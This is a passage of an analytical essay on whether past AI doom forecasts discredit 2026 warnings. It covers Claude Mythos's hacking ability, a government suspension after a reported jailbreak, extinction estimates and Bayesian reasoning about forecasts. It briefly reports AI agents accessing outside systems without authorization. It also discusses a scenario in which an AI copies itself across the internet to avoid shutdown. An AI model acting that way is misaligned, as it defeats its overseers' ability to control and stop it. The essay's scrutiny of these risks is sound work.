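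Marcus also thinks the early forecasts did harm, because the loudest doomers oversold language models and so drowned out calmer predictions and drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and pornographic deepfakes. He fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". The companies made early forecasts too, and Amodei's wrong forecast about coding gave listeners a good reason to discount the next one. Marcus offers no evidence of how much the forecasts reduced trust, but Krishnan's anger, if he reports it correctly, is an example of the reaction he feared.

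### What a later date changes

Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Marcus, who also thinks AGI is not imminent, believes society should work much harder on AI safety. "Even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot," he wrote.

They can disagree because when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are separate questions. The panel gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. If its arrival carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, a number used here only for illustration, the risk over the century would be 8%, whether the most likely date was 2030 or 2060. To lower that figure, a person has to argue that AGI may never come or that it will be safer when it does. A disappointing model in 2025 is slight evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second.

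The date of AGI's arrival matters a great deal for what to do now. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that moving the median forecast from six years to fifteen makes little difference to most decisions, and that a change in the chance of a very early arrival matters more. He would expect strategies to change substantially if the probability of AI fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. By this standard, GPT-5 offered some reassurance about the following year or so, and officials could reasonably have postponed measures that were useful only in an emergency.

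Mowshowitz compared Krishnan's reasoning to concluding in 1911 that the danger of war between the great powers had passed, because no war had followed a 1906 warning that the risk was growing. The comparison explains the logical error well, but it is no better as evidence than Bailey's list of famines that never happened, because Mowshowitz chose a case in which the predicted disaster did happen.

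The one good argument that a later arrival makes AGI less dangerous is that people can use the extra time. Rohit Krishnan argues that engineers make technology safe as they build it, by fixing the problems that each version reveals, since nobody would drive a car that sometimes exploded. If he is right, twenty more years of imperfect models would leave AGI safer than two more years would. As with Bailey's trial and error, this works only if people can correct the first serious fault, and only if somebody works on the problems in the meantime. A government that stops preparing because it is told AGI is not imminent loses most of the benefit of the delay.

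## The warnings of 2026: Claude Mythos and human extinction

In August 2025, Sacks and Krishnan declared that AI warnings made months or years earlier had been wrong. In 2026, officials and commentators used the same argument against warnings that were only days old. Nobody could know yet whether the new warnings would come true, so the argument depended entirely on the record of the earlier ones.

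### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos, because of its hacking ability. Most software contains flaws that its makers haven't noticed. A model that finds them easily helps the makers repair them, but it also helps anyone who wants to break in. Giving selected companies early access lets them start repairs before attackers can use the model. By early May roughly 50 companies could use a preview, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

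Anthropic made a claim about what Mythos could already do and took a precaution because of it. Neither was a forecast, but people could test the claim immediately.

Critics pointed instead to earlier warnings. Fat Tail Daily (2026), an investment newsletter, recalled that Amodei ran research at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and accused him of turning such announcements into "a recurring product launch strategy". It also listed Anthropic's warnings about autonomous agents and bioweapons, and Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. None of these is a clear failure, and the jobs forecast runs to 2030. The list shows that Amodei often issues warnings, but not that they are often wrong.

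Sacks complained of a "pattern" of scaring people, but he conceded that the cyber threat might be real. The concession matters more because it means he did not use the pattern to dismiss the danger.

Commentators compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, treated Sacks's argument as an example and joked that the boy was now selling shares in "Wolf Inc." He also noted that people who use the fable usually leave out its ending, in which the wolf comes and eats the sheep. Unlike the villagers, who had only the boy's word to go on, people outside Anthropic could check its warnings about Mythos for themselves.

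The British government's AI Security Institute did so, giving Mythos a simulated attack with 32 steps. The model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model would need to succeed at each about 96% of the time to finish that often. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Success in a simulation also doesn't establish that Mythos could break into a well-defended company with staff watching for intruders. But the institute doesn't sell models, and its result supports the central part of Anthropic's claim. In February 2019, no independent researcher could test the full GPT-2 this way.

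Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had a similar model, GPT 5.4-cyber. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, wrote in mid-April that it and Mythos both represented "a step up in AI capability".

American officials acted as if the danger was real. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). The National Security Agency used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. When Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of fear-mongering, proposed to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds.

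These officials had little reason to help Anthropic. Platformer reported that the administration was in court defending its decision to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use".

A skeptic can still argue that limiting the release made Mythos look more valuable. The White House also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. If the worry was justified, the company had a commercial reason to keep the release small. Such motives could explain the publicity around Mythos, but not its performance in a test that Anthropic didn't run.

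### The order that Trump canceled and then signed

Mythos led the Trump administration to reconsider government oversight of new AI models, which it had earlier rejected. President Biden had ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. In June 2025 his Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". In early May 2026, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the center early access to theirs.

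Trump planned to sign an executive order on the subject on May 21, with technology executives present, but called it off a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the order might "get in the way of" the American lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted".

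That description leaves out much of the support for the draft. The push for testing followed alarm among banks and other institutions about software flaws, a concern Bessent had also voiced in public. The 2008 dispute over takeoff speeds has no bearing on whether bankers should worry about an existing model. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who has advised a Senate committee, gave Binkley and O'Brien a better argument against the draft. She called testing the most capable models before release a "reasonable idea", but said it could greatly reduce innovation and speed if the reviews took too long.

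Trump signed a similar order in private on June 2. He cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. The order set up the following arrangement:

- Several agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
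- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.
- The Treasury heads a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate the repairs.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any mandatory license or permit. In its opening section, reprinted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), Trump stated that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". The order contradicts the broader claim that warnings about AI safety had turned out to be empty, but it does not contradict what Trump said in September, because a person can accept that AI affects national security and still think extinction far-fetched.

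### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days later, on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, already known flaws. Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government had described only one method, and only verbally. The method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix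 its faults, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

The two sides had swapped their usual positions. Anthropic argued that the government was exaggerating a danger, and the government withdrew a product because someone might use it to cause harm. Sacks, who had helped stop the May draft, defended the decision. If Anthropic's account is accurate, officials acted on weaker public evidence than the company had given for restricting Mythos. But that account comes from the company the order targeted, and the government may have had information it did not share.

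An official who withdraws a model because it might be misused is taking a precaution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The administration issued its directive before any attack had proved the danger, and it would have been odd to call the directive a failed prediction if no attack followed.

### The extinction warnings of September

The warnings about human extinction went much further than anything Anthropic had claimed about Mythos, and were much harder to test. Over the summer, AI agents at leading laboratories accessed outside computer systems without authorization. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to set up international safeguards that would let countries jointly slow automated AI research.

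On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI over the previous three years. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The post drew more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*.

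Coxon's most quoted sentence is a claim about what his colleagues believe, and people could check it by asking them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work (getting AI systems to act in line with human interests), wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, another member of the alignment team, said on September 11 that he had left the company two weeks earlier. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable".

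The answers show that Coxon was not inventing the belief. But they came from only a few colleagues, and people without such fears had less reason to post that week, so the answers do not establish what most AI developers think.

He went further in interviews, saying there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" if development continued at its current rate, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. On Fox News he warned that self-improving systems could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade unless developers slowed down. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a hostile commentary, reproduces this second warning, which is about AI's capabilities rather than how it would use them.

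Amodei published his essay on September 12. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and he called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he proposed international cooperation and asked laboratories to let outside evaluators monitor safety practices and report incidents, which he said Anthropic would do whether or not others followed. His best-known estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, 10% to 25%, is older and undated.

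| Speaker | What would happen | Stated chance | Deadline | Verdict in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on X | AI "could kill us all" (reported as the belief of its developers) | None | End of the decade | Not a prediction |
| Coxon, in an interview | Everyone could die if development does not slow down | "a strong chance" | "the immediate future" | Not yet due |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | September 2036 | Not yet due |
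| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 10% is "not unreasonable" | September 2036 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, before 2026 | AI destroys humanity | 10% to 25% | None | Not yet due |

Hubinger's statement is the clearest of these because he named an event, a probability and a time period. Coxon's "strong chance" and "immediate future" are vague enough that he and his critics could disagree for years about whether he had been wrong.

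None of the figures comes from a calculation that others can repeat. Hubinger cited the lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence as a reason to worry, but that does not explain why the figure should be 10% rather than 2% or 40%. Critics can fairly say that a number like this is one expert's judgment, though the same applies to an estimate close to zero.

### Can people switch it off?

In his first response, Trump told reporters who asked about the danger, "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." Coxon had told CBS News that people could not rely on unplugging a dangerous system, because it might already have copied itself over the internet to other computers, perhaps thousands of times, and the copies might cooperate.

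Nobody's record of predictions can settle this disagreement about how AI would behave. For Coxon's scenario to happen, the system must want to avoid being shut down, or act as if it did. It must also be able to steal its own weights and find computers powerful enough to run them, which for the largest models means racks of specialized chips whose owners may notice. Each of these is an obstacle today. It is less clear whether they would stop a system that is better than any human at hacking, and a general assurance that "something" will stop it does not answer that question.

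Some members of Congress do not assume that an AI off switch already exists. CBN mentions a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act. The Frontier Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced, would place independent government auditors inside AI laboratories and give the federal government a way to shut down agents in an emergency. Its supporters range from Senator Bernie Sanders on the left to Representative Anna Paulina Luna on the right.

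### From "things that won't happen" to "hoax"

On September 10, reporters asked Trump as he left Dallas whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard. He said his concern was losing to China, which he estimated was about a year behind the United States.

Three days later, in Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Later that day he denied minimizing the risks and said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", according to WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. His claim that these things "won't happen" is also a prediction, and he gave no deadline, probability or evidence for it. By the standard that applies to Coxon's and Hubinger's predictions, it is too early to judge his as well.

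On September 14 he posted repeatedly about AI on Truth Social, writing that it needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and calling himself "the Hoax Buster". He used "hoax" to mean the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world and that robots would march into American cities. None of the September warnings quoted above mentions marching robots. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he put the fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and his two impeachments.

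That day he also telephoned the All-In Summit, a conference run by Sacks's podcast, during an interview with Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax," then said that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently. The two remarks are hard to reconcile if he meant that all AI risk is a hoax, but he may have meant that only the talk of extinction is false and that AI still carries ordinary risks. That would be a coherent position, close to the one in his June order.

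In a post quoted by The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump also tried to raise suspicion by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But Sacks had long argued that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would gain from it. They cannot both be right about the same rules. If regulation would ruin the companies, their support for it is a sign of sincerity. They have a selfish motive if it would protect them from competitors, but then Trump's warning about bankruptcy is wrong.

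### "The same people"

Trump first made the failed-prediction argument in his posts by comparing warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. On September 14 he wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centers are bad for a neighborhood "are the same people" who had said climate change would extinguish the world, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. "That HOAX never worked out for them," he added. He repeated the comparison on September 21, attributing to "the same people" the claim that "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

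He was therefore claiming both that a climate prediction had failed and that the people who made it are the ones now warning about AI.

Trump named nobody, but his wording recalls a January 2019 remark by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. She was dramatizing a report from the UN's climate panel, which had found that emissions would have to fall steeply by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. The panel did not say that everyone would die. Her claim was conditional, and its 12 years run until January 2031, so it had not failed by September 2026. Taken literally, it will almost certainly prove wrong, and she deserves criticism for it.

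Trump's other statements in the post are false. He wrote that the planet "was cooling, not warming, and nobody was dead". Raw Story notes that NASA, under his own administration, has published a page rejecting the claim of cooling. *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*, an article in the left-wing outlet Truthout, cites a *Lancet* report that put deaths from heat exposure at an average of 546,000 a year over the past decade. Climate change did not cause all of those deaths, since heat also killed people before the climate warmed, but the same report found that 84% of recent heat-wave days would not have occurred without climate change.

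The second claim matters more, because a person's record is a legitimate reason to trust or distrust their next forecast. If Hubinger had predicted the end of the world several times already, listeners should discount his 10%. But Trump cited no climate forecast by Hubinger, Coxon, Benton, Hinton or Amodei. They are AI researchers whose warnings draw on work with AI systems. Musk and Altman, who publicly agreed with Amodei, run companies that build such systems.

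The claim fits some politicians better. Sanders, for instance, has campaigned on climate change for years and now supports the Frontier Act. But Luna and Obernolte, both Republicans, support the act too. Trump's sentence also combined the researchers with opponents of data centers, a much larger and quite different group. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75% of respondents opposed data center development in their own communities. Many presumably worry about electricity bills and water, while the researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on data centers for their work.

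House Speaker Mike Johnson made a version of the claim that does not require the people giving the current warnings to be the same people who gave the earlier ones. He told reporters on September 15 that by "hoax" Trump meant "we've all seen this movie before", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. In Johnson's account, someone invents a catastrophe, the media and social media spread it, and everybody says that we will all be dead in ten years. He said Trump's point was that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years".

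This is the failed-prediction argument in its plainest form, without the false claim about who had been wrong. But it is a weak answer to the warning Johnson chose to reject, Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Someone who puts the chance at 10% agrees with Johnson that we will probably not all be dead, but disagrees about whether that risk is acceptable. Johnson came closer to refuting Coxon, whose "strong chance" sounds like a much higher figure.

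Johnson was also less dismissive than this explanation suggests. Two days earlier he had called for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", and had proposed bringing the industry's leaders into one room. He opposed a moratorium and emergency legislation because he thought either would let China catch up.

### Sacks tells the companies to "go ahead"

Sacks answered Amodei and Altman on September 13 without mentioning earlier predictions. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote on X. If the unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported the decision and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

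In the first sentence, Sacks concedes that the companies might know something about unreleased models that he does not. A year earlier, in August 2025, he had judged progress from released models and public benchmarks. If the companies do know more, the public record of AI is a poor guide to what insiders fear, whether or not their earlier warnings were right.

Sacks then turned to the companies' motives and wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled "a truly damaging cyberattack". This is probably true, and it gives them a selfish reason for caution. But they would only face that liability if such an attack were possible, so Sacks conceded part of what they were warning about.

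In his interview with CBS News, Sacks called the fears a "panic" and said that political actors had an incentive to amplify them in an election season. According to Basu, he and his co-hosts had already suggested on their podcast that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. But Sacks also told CBS, "I think these risks can be managed, and I do not want to stop." He said that responsibility lay with the developers, and that any company that could not make its products safe should "step aside for people who can do that". He said to Amodei, "If you can't control it, then don't do it."

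Sacks's advice has an obvious appeal, because people will ask why a company that says its own work might kill everyone does not stop. Amodei told CBS that the industry had "lied to people about the fact that this technology had risks". Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, a step that fits Sacks's advice. The delay is hard to explain as marketing, since a company that wanted to profit from fear would have sold shares while fear was highest.

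The advice has a problem that Sacks described in the same interview. He said that if American developers paused, the Chinese "will race ahead. It's pretty clear they're not going to stop." The same reasoning applies to competing American companies. If Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI and the rest gain on it, and a developer that may be less careful builds the dangerous model at about the same time. That is why Amodei asked for coordination among companies and governments. Someone who thinks the risks are manageable can reject his request, but Sacks's premises do not imply that each company could solve the problem by itself.

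### A divided administration and a voluntary accord

Officials disagreed. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned about an unchecked intelligence explosion, but that "most of the administration is accelerationist", meaning in favor of faster development. The source was anonymous and came from an industry that was lobbying the government, but Bessent's behavior since April is consistent with this account, as is the confusion in May, when Booth attributed the canceled order to "fractures" within the administration. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said on September 13 that officials in charge of cyber and technology policy would meet that week to discuss the next steps.

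Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS told the newspaper that Mythos had "spooked the federal government". Officials could see Mythos find flaws in software that their own agencies used, which helps explain why the government could take one of Anthropic's warnings seriously while the president dismissed another. No such demonstration exists for extinction, and anyone who waits for one will have no chance to act afterwards. But people can also easily exaggerate a danger that nobody can demonstrate, and the researchers had not solved this problem.

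Trump continued to use the argument while his administration negotiated. In his September 21 post, he promised to "only encourage" AI and called the warnings "more of a Hoax" than climate change. He also wrote, "We will be careful", and said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

Eight days later he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It leaves responsibility with the developers, as Sacks wanted, whereas the Frontier Act would have given auditors government authority. A company could withdraw if it came to see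 its auditor as an obstacle in a close race.

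## What past non-events show about catastrophic risk

Policymakers who argue that AI doom predictions have already failed treat the absence of past disasters as evidence about future ones. The strength of that evidence depends on what the earlier warnings claimed. For each case, the table lists the harm at stake and a verdict on the main statements.

| Date | Statement | Harm at stake | Verdict in October 2026 |
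|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 and 2014 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect one AI to pull far ahead of all others | Loss of human control | Condition never met |
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 in case people misuse it | Spam, fake news | Not a prediction |
| November 2019 | OpenAI expects more misuse if text generators become more reliable | Spam, fake news | Borne out, by Clark's account |
| March 2023 | The pause letter asks for six months without stronger models | "Profound risks" | Not a prediction |
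| March 2023 | Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI, built under current conditions, to kill everyone | Extinction | Condition never met |
| July 2023 | Amodei sees a "substantial risk" that AI without guardrails will supply the missing knowledge for biological weapons by mid-2026 | Mass death | Partly borne out |
| October 2023 | Gopal and colleagues expect open weights to spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents | Mass death | Not yet due |
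| January 2024 | The World Economic Forum says synthetic content will damage economies and fracture societies within two years | Political disorder | Mostly failed |
| March 2025 | Amodei expects AI to write 90% of code by September | None | Failed |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* describes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 | Extinction, in one ending | Not yet due |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability | Cyberattacks | Not a prediction; a British test supported the claim about its ability |
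| September 2026 | Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Extinction | Not yet due |

The failed-prediction argument is right that no mass death followed any of these warnings. But only two of the twelve statements clearly failed, and neither was about mass death. The World Economic Forum's was about false information, and Amodei's was about how much work AI would do. Of the statements about mass death, extinction or loss of control, only Amodei's forecast about biology has passed its deadline, and it partly came true. The twelve statements therefore include no dated forecast of an AI catastrophe that has either failed or come true.

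Both forecasters overestimated how quickly people would respond to a technology. Fake videos changed few votes, as far as anyone can tell, and programmers took longer than Amodei expected to hand over their work. Marcus quotes a similar explanation from Casey Mock, who thinks doomers treat people as game pieces that respond sensibly to careful arguments, and leave out impulse, ideology and petty rivalry. Mock was writing about Yudkowsky's circle, which includes neither forecaster, but the mistake is common. It is a good reason to distrust forecasts of how society will react to AI, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of AI's capabilities, which expert panels have recently underestimated.

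### How much a quiet period proves

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. A person starts with a prior, the probability they gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. They multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds stay the same if the ratio is 1 and change very little if it is close to 1.

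Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and none occurs before 2026. If AI will not cause one this century, it was certain that none would occur before 2026. If it will, the chance of seeing none by then depends on how much of the risk fell in the early years.

If only 2% of the risk fell before 2026, the likelihood ratio is 0.98, and the probability falls from 10% to 0.098 ÷ (0.098 + 0.9), or about 9.8%. If 90% of the risk fell before 2026, the ratio is 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%. Anyone who expected disaster by 2025 should have changed their mind, but none of the people in the table had put most of the risk that early.

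The same calculation shows how Hubinger's estimate should change. If he spread a risk of exactly 10% evenly over ten years, a quiet first year would lower the chance for the remaining nine to about 9.1%. If nothing has happened by September 2036, that will be consistent with his estimate, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

Doomers who keep moving the date aren't always acting in bad faith, though critics often complain about it. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of someone who rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 appears. Similarly, a forecaster who always says "about twenty years" could be right each time if the yearly risk stayed constant.

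This defense works only if the forecaster knows how many sides the die has, and nobody knows the yearly risk from AI. Survival is therefore evidence about that risk. Nearly seven years have passed since OpenAI released the full GPT-2. If the yearly chance of catastrophe had been 50%, the world would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving seven years. At a yearly risk of 10%, the chance of survival would have been 48%. It would have been 93% at a yearly risk of 1%, and more than 99% at 0.1%.

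Seven years without a catastrophe thus come close to ruling out the highest rate but barely help distinguish between the two lowest, 1% and 0.1% a year. Yet over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, a 1% annual risk adds up to a 52% chance of catastrophe, while a 0.1% risk adds up to 7%. The annual risk has probably also changed as models have improved, which makes the early years an even poorer guide to future risk.

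### What a false alarm does to the next warning

A false alarm may be evidence that the person who raised it is unreliable, even if it is weak evidence about the danger itself. For example, a person might warn about 95% of dangerous models but also about 90% of harmless ones. If 5% of new models are dangerous, then out of 1,000 models, the 50 dangerous ones would prompt about 48 warnings and the 950 harmless ones would prompt 855. A warning from this person would therefore raise the probability that a model is dangerous only from 5% to about 5.3%. The table compares this person with a more selective one.

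| Warner | Alarms over harmless models | Alarms over dangerous models | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 90% | 95% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Selective | 10% | 95% | 33% | 0.3% |

False alarms damage a warner's credibility. Listeners who discover that they are dealing with the indiscriminate warner should return to a probability of about 5%, not zero, because the alarm gave them almost no information. An alarm could push the probability below 5% only if the warner were more likely to raise it for a harmless model than for a dangerous one, and nobody accuses Anthropic of that.

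To show that a company warns indiscriminately, a critic has to count the models it released without a warning as well as the warnings. Fat Tail Daily's list of Amodei's warnings leaves out those models, so it cannot establish how indiscriminate he is. Listeners may also remember a warning as more confident than it was. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a reader expected that if AGI does not arrive soon, many people will believe that forecasters had confidently predicted it would.

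A better argument for policymakers is that the original 5% estimate may have been too high if many models in a row prove harmless. Twenty harmless models in a row are about 2.3 times as likely if 1% of models are dangerous as if 5% are. This is moderate evidence for the lower rate, and it is a good guide to the next model only if that model resembles the previous twenty.

### The long record of failed apocalypses

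Bailey's four prophecies of famine, extinction, nuclear war and oil shortage are part of a longer history of predicted catastrophes. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor dates the popular fear that technology will destroy civilization to the years after the First World War, and finds nothing like it during the Industrial Revolution. The expected cause has since shifted from ever more powerful weapons to radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. He thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't arrived after about twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the argument for it.

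James Lewis takes a harder line in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calling the fear of AI "the latest in a series of panics". One of his examples is a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would rapidly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as wrong because he puts Covid-19's death toll at 7 million over three years. But that is roughly the number of deaths countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit came much closer than Lewis suggests.

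*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, responds to a still broader version of the argument from the political scientist Ryan Briggs. Briggs pointed out that people have predicted the end of the world for ages, often at the hands of gods, and have always been wrong. One reply is that today's arguments are much more sophisticated. That may be true, but Ehrlich could have said the same about his famine forecasts, so the reply is persuasive only if someone identifies what the older arguments lacked.

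Landau-Taylor's list also contains several kinds of non-event. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Civilization survived the war, so his prediction failed. Landau-Taylor credits people of that period with foreseeing the bombing of cities, though they greatly overestimated its effects. Clark judged his own warnings about GPT-2 similarly.

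The forecasts of deadly fallout and nuclear winter assumed a large nuclear war, which has not occurred. In the case of the pollution warnings, Landau-Taylor says that industry solved the problem, but he adds that most wealthy countries mandated the necessary improvements during the 1970s, so governments did act on the danger. The predictions of overpopulation and exhausted resources failed much more clearly.

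Even if all seven of the older fears count as failures, the eighth could still come true. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has never happened in *n* comparable trials, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of happening next time is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Seven failures give an estimate of 11%, and a hundred give about 1%. The rule shows that the estimate falls slowly even after many failures. Its figures are not estimates of the risk from AI, because the fears on the list are not comparable trials and people know a good deal about each of them. But even a 1% chance of extinction would justify considerable precautions.

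Lewis makes one exception, for nuclear war, and it undermines his inference. He regards nuclear war as a real existential threat, which countries have since reduced by dismantling weapons, but it has not happened either. If the absence of a disaster proved that the danger was imaginary, he would have to count nuclear war as another panic.

Landau-Taylor makes the more careful claim that the record should make people suspicious of how such stories spread, but that they should still judge each prediction on its technical merits. He also accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time.

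### Theories that never risk refutation

Landau-Taylor's stronger complaint is that careful intellectuals speak only of possible scenarios, so events never publicly prove them wrong, while activists, journalists and novelists spread a more vivid version without the qualifications. He cites Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 analysis of when "transformative AI" might arrive. To make the analysis easier, she assumed a path of development that she called "relatively unrealistic". He also notes that Yudkowsky makes a point of not giving dates. He thinks such writers jump from saying that an apocalypse is possible to saying that it is close, and that their calculations lend authority to what is really a feeling.

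Bayes' theorem makes this complaint precise. If a quiet decade is equally likely whether a theory is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the quiet decade cannot count against the theory. Events that are equally likely either way also cannot support it. Someone who predicts doom and treats each new incident as confirmation must accept that an absence of incidents would have been evidence against the prediction.

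The complaint that doom predictions can't be tested is fair when applied to Yudkowsky's 2023 warning about a "too-powerful AI", but not to Hubinger's estimate or *AI 2027*, which are specific enough to check. A theory can be true even if it can't be tested in advance, but its supporters must then rely entirely on argument and can't reasonably expect listeners to be as confident as they are.

### The cost of heeding every alarm

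Warnings can also do harm when governments act on them. Lewis fears that rules written in response to exaggerated danger will stifle economies and hurt poorer people more than elites. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause enacted by a democratic legislature could do significant harm if the restricted systems would never have become a malign superintelligence.

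In the earlier example, a government that obeyed every alarm from the indiscriminate warner would delay 18 harmless models for each dangerous one it caught, compared with only two if it followed the selective warner. At a 5.3% chance of danger, a measure that always works is worth taking if the harm it prevents is at least 19 times as large as the harm it causes.

A measure that imposes only a small burden can pass this test on weak evidence. The voluntary 30-day government review in Trump's June 2026 order asks little of a developer compared with the damage a serious cyberattack could do. Stopping the industry's most advanced work for years is much harder to justify. It is not enough to reply that extinction would be worse than any harm from stopping, because by that reasoning even a tiny probability of extinction would justify almost any restriction. Governments need better evidence than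 someone's warning before they adopt such severe measures.

### Why earlier safety may not carry over

Scott Alexander, who graded the surveys of AI experts, tells of a man experimenting with a drug. A friend says that nobody knows whether the drug is safe. The man takes 100 milligrams and feels fine. The friend advises against taking 250 milligrams, and later 500, but the man takes both doses without harm. He decides that his friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

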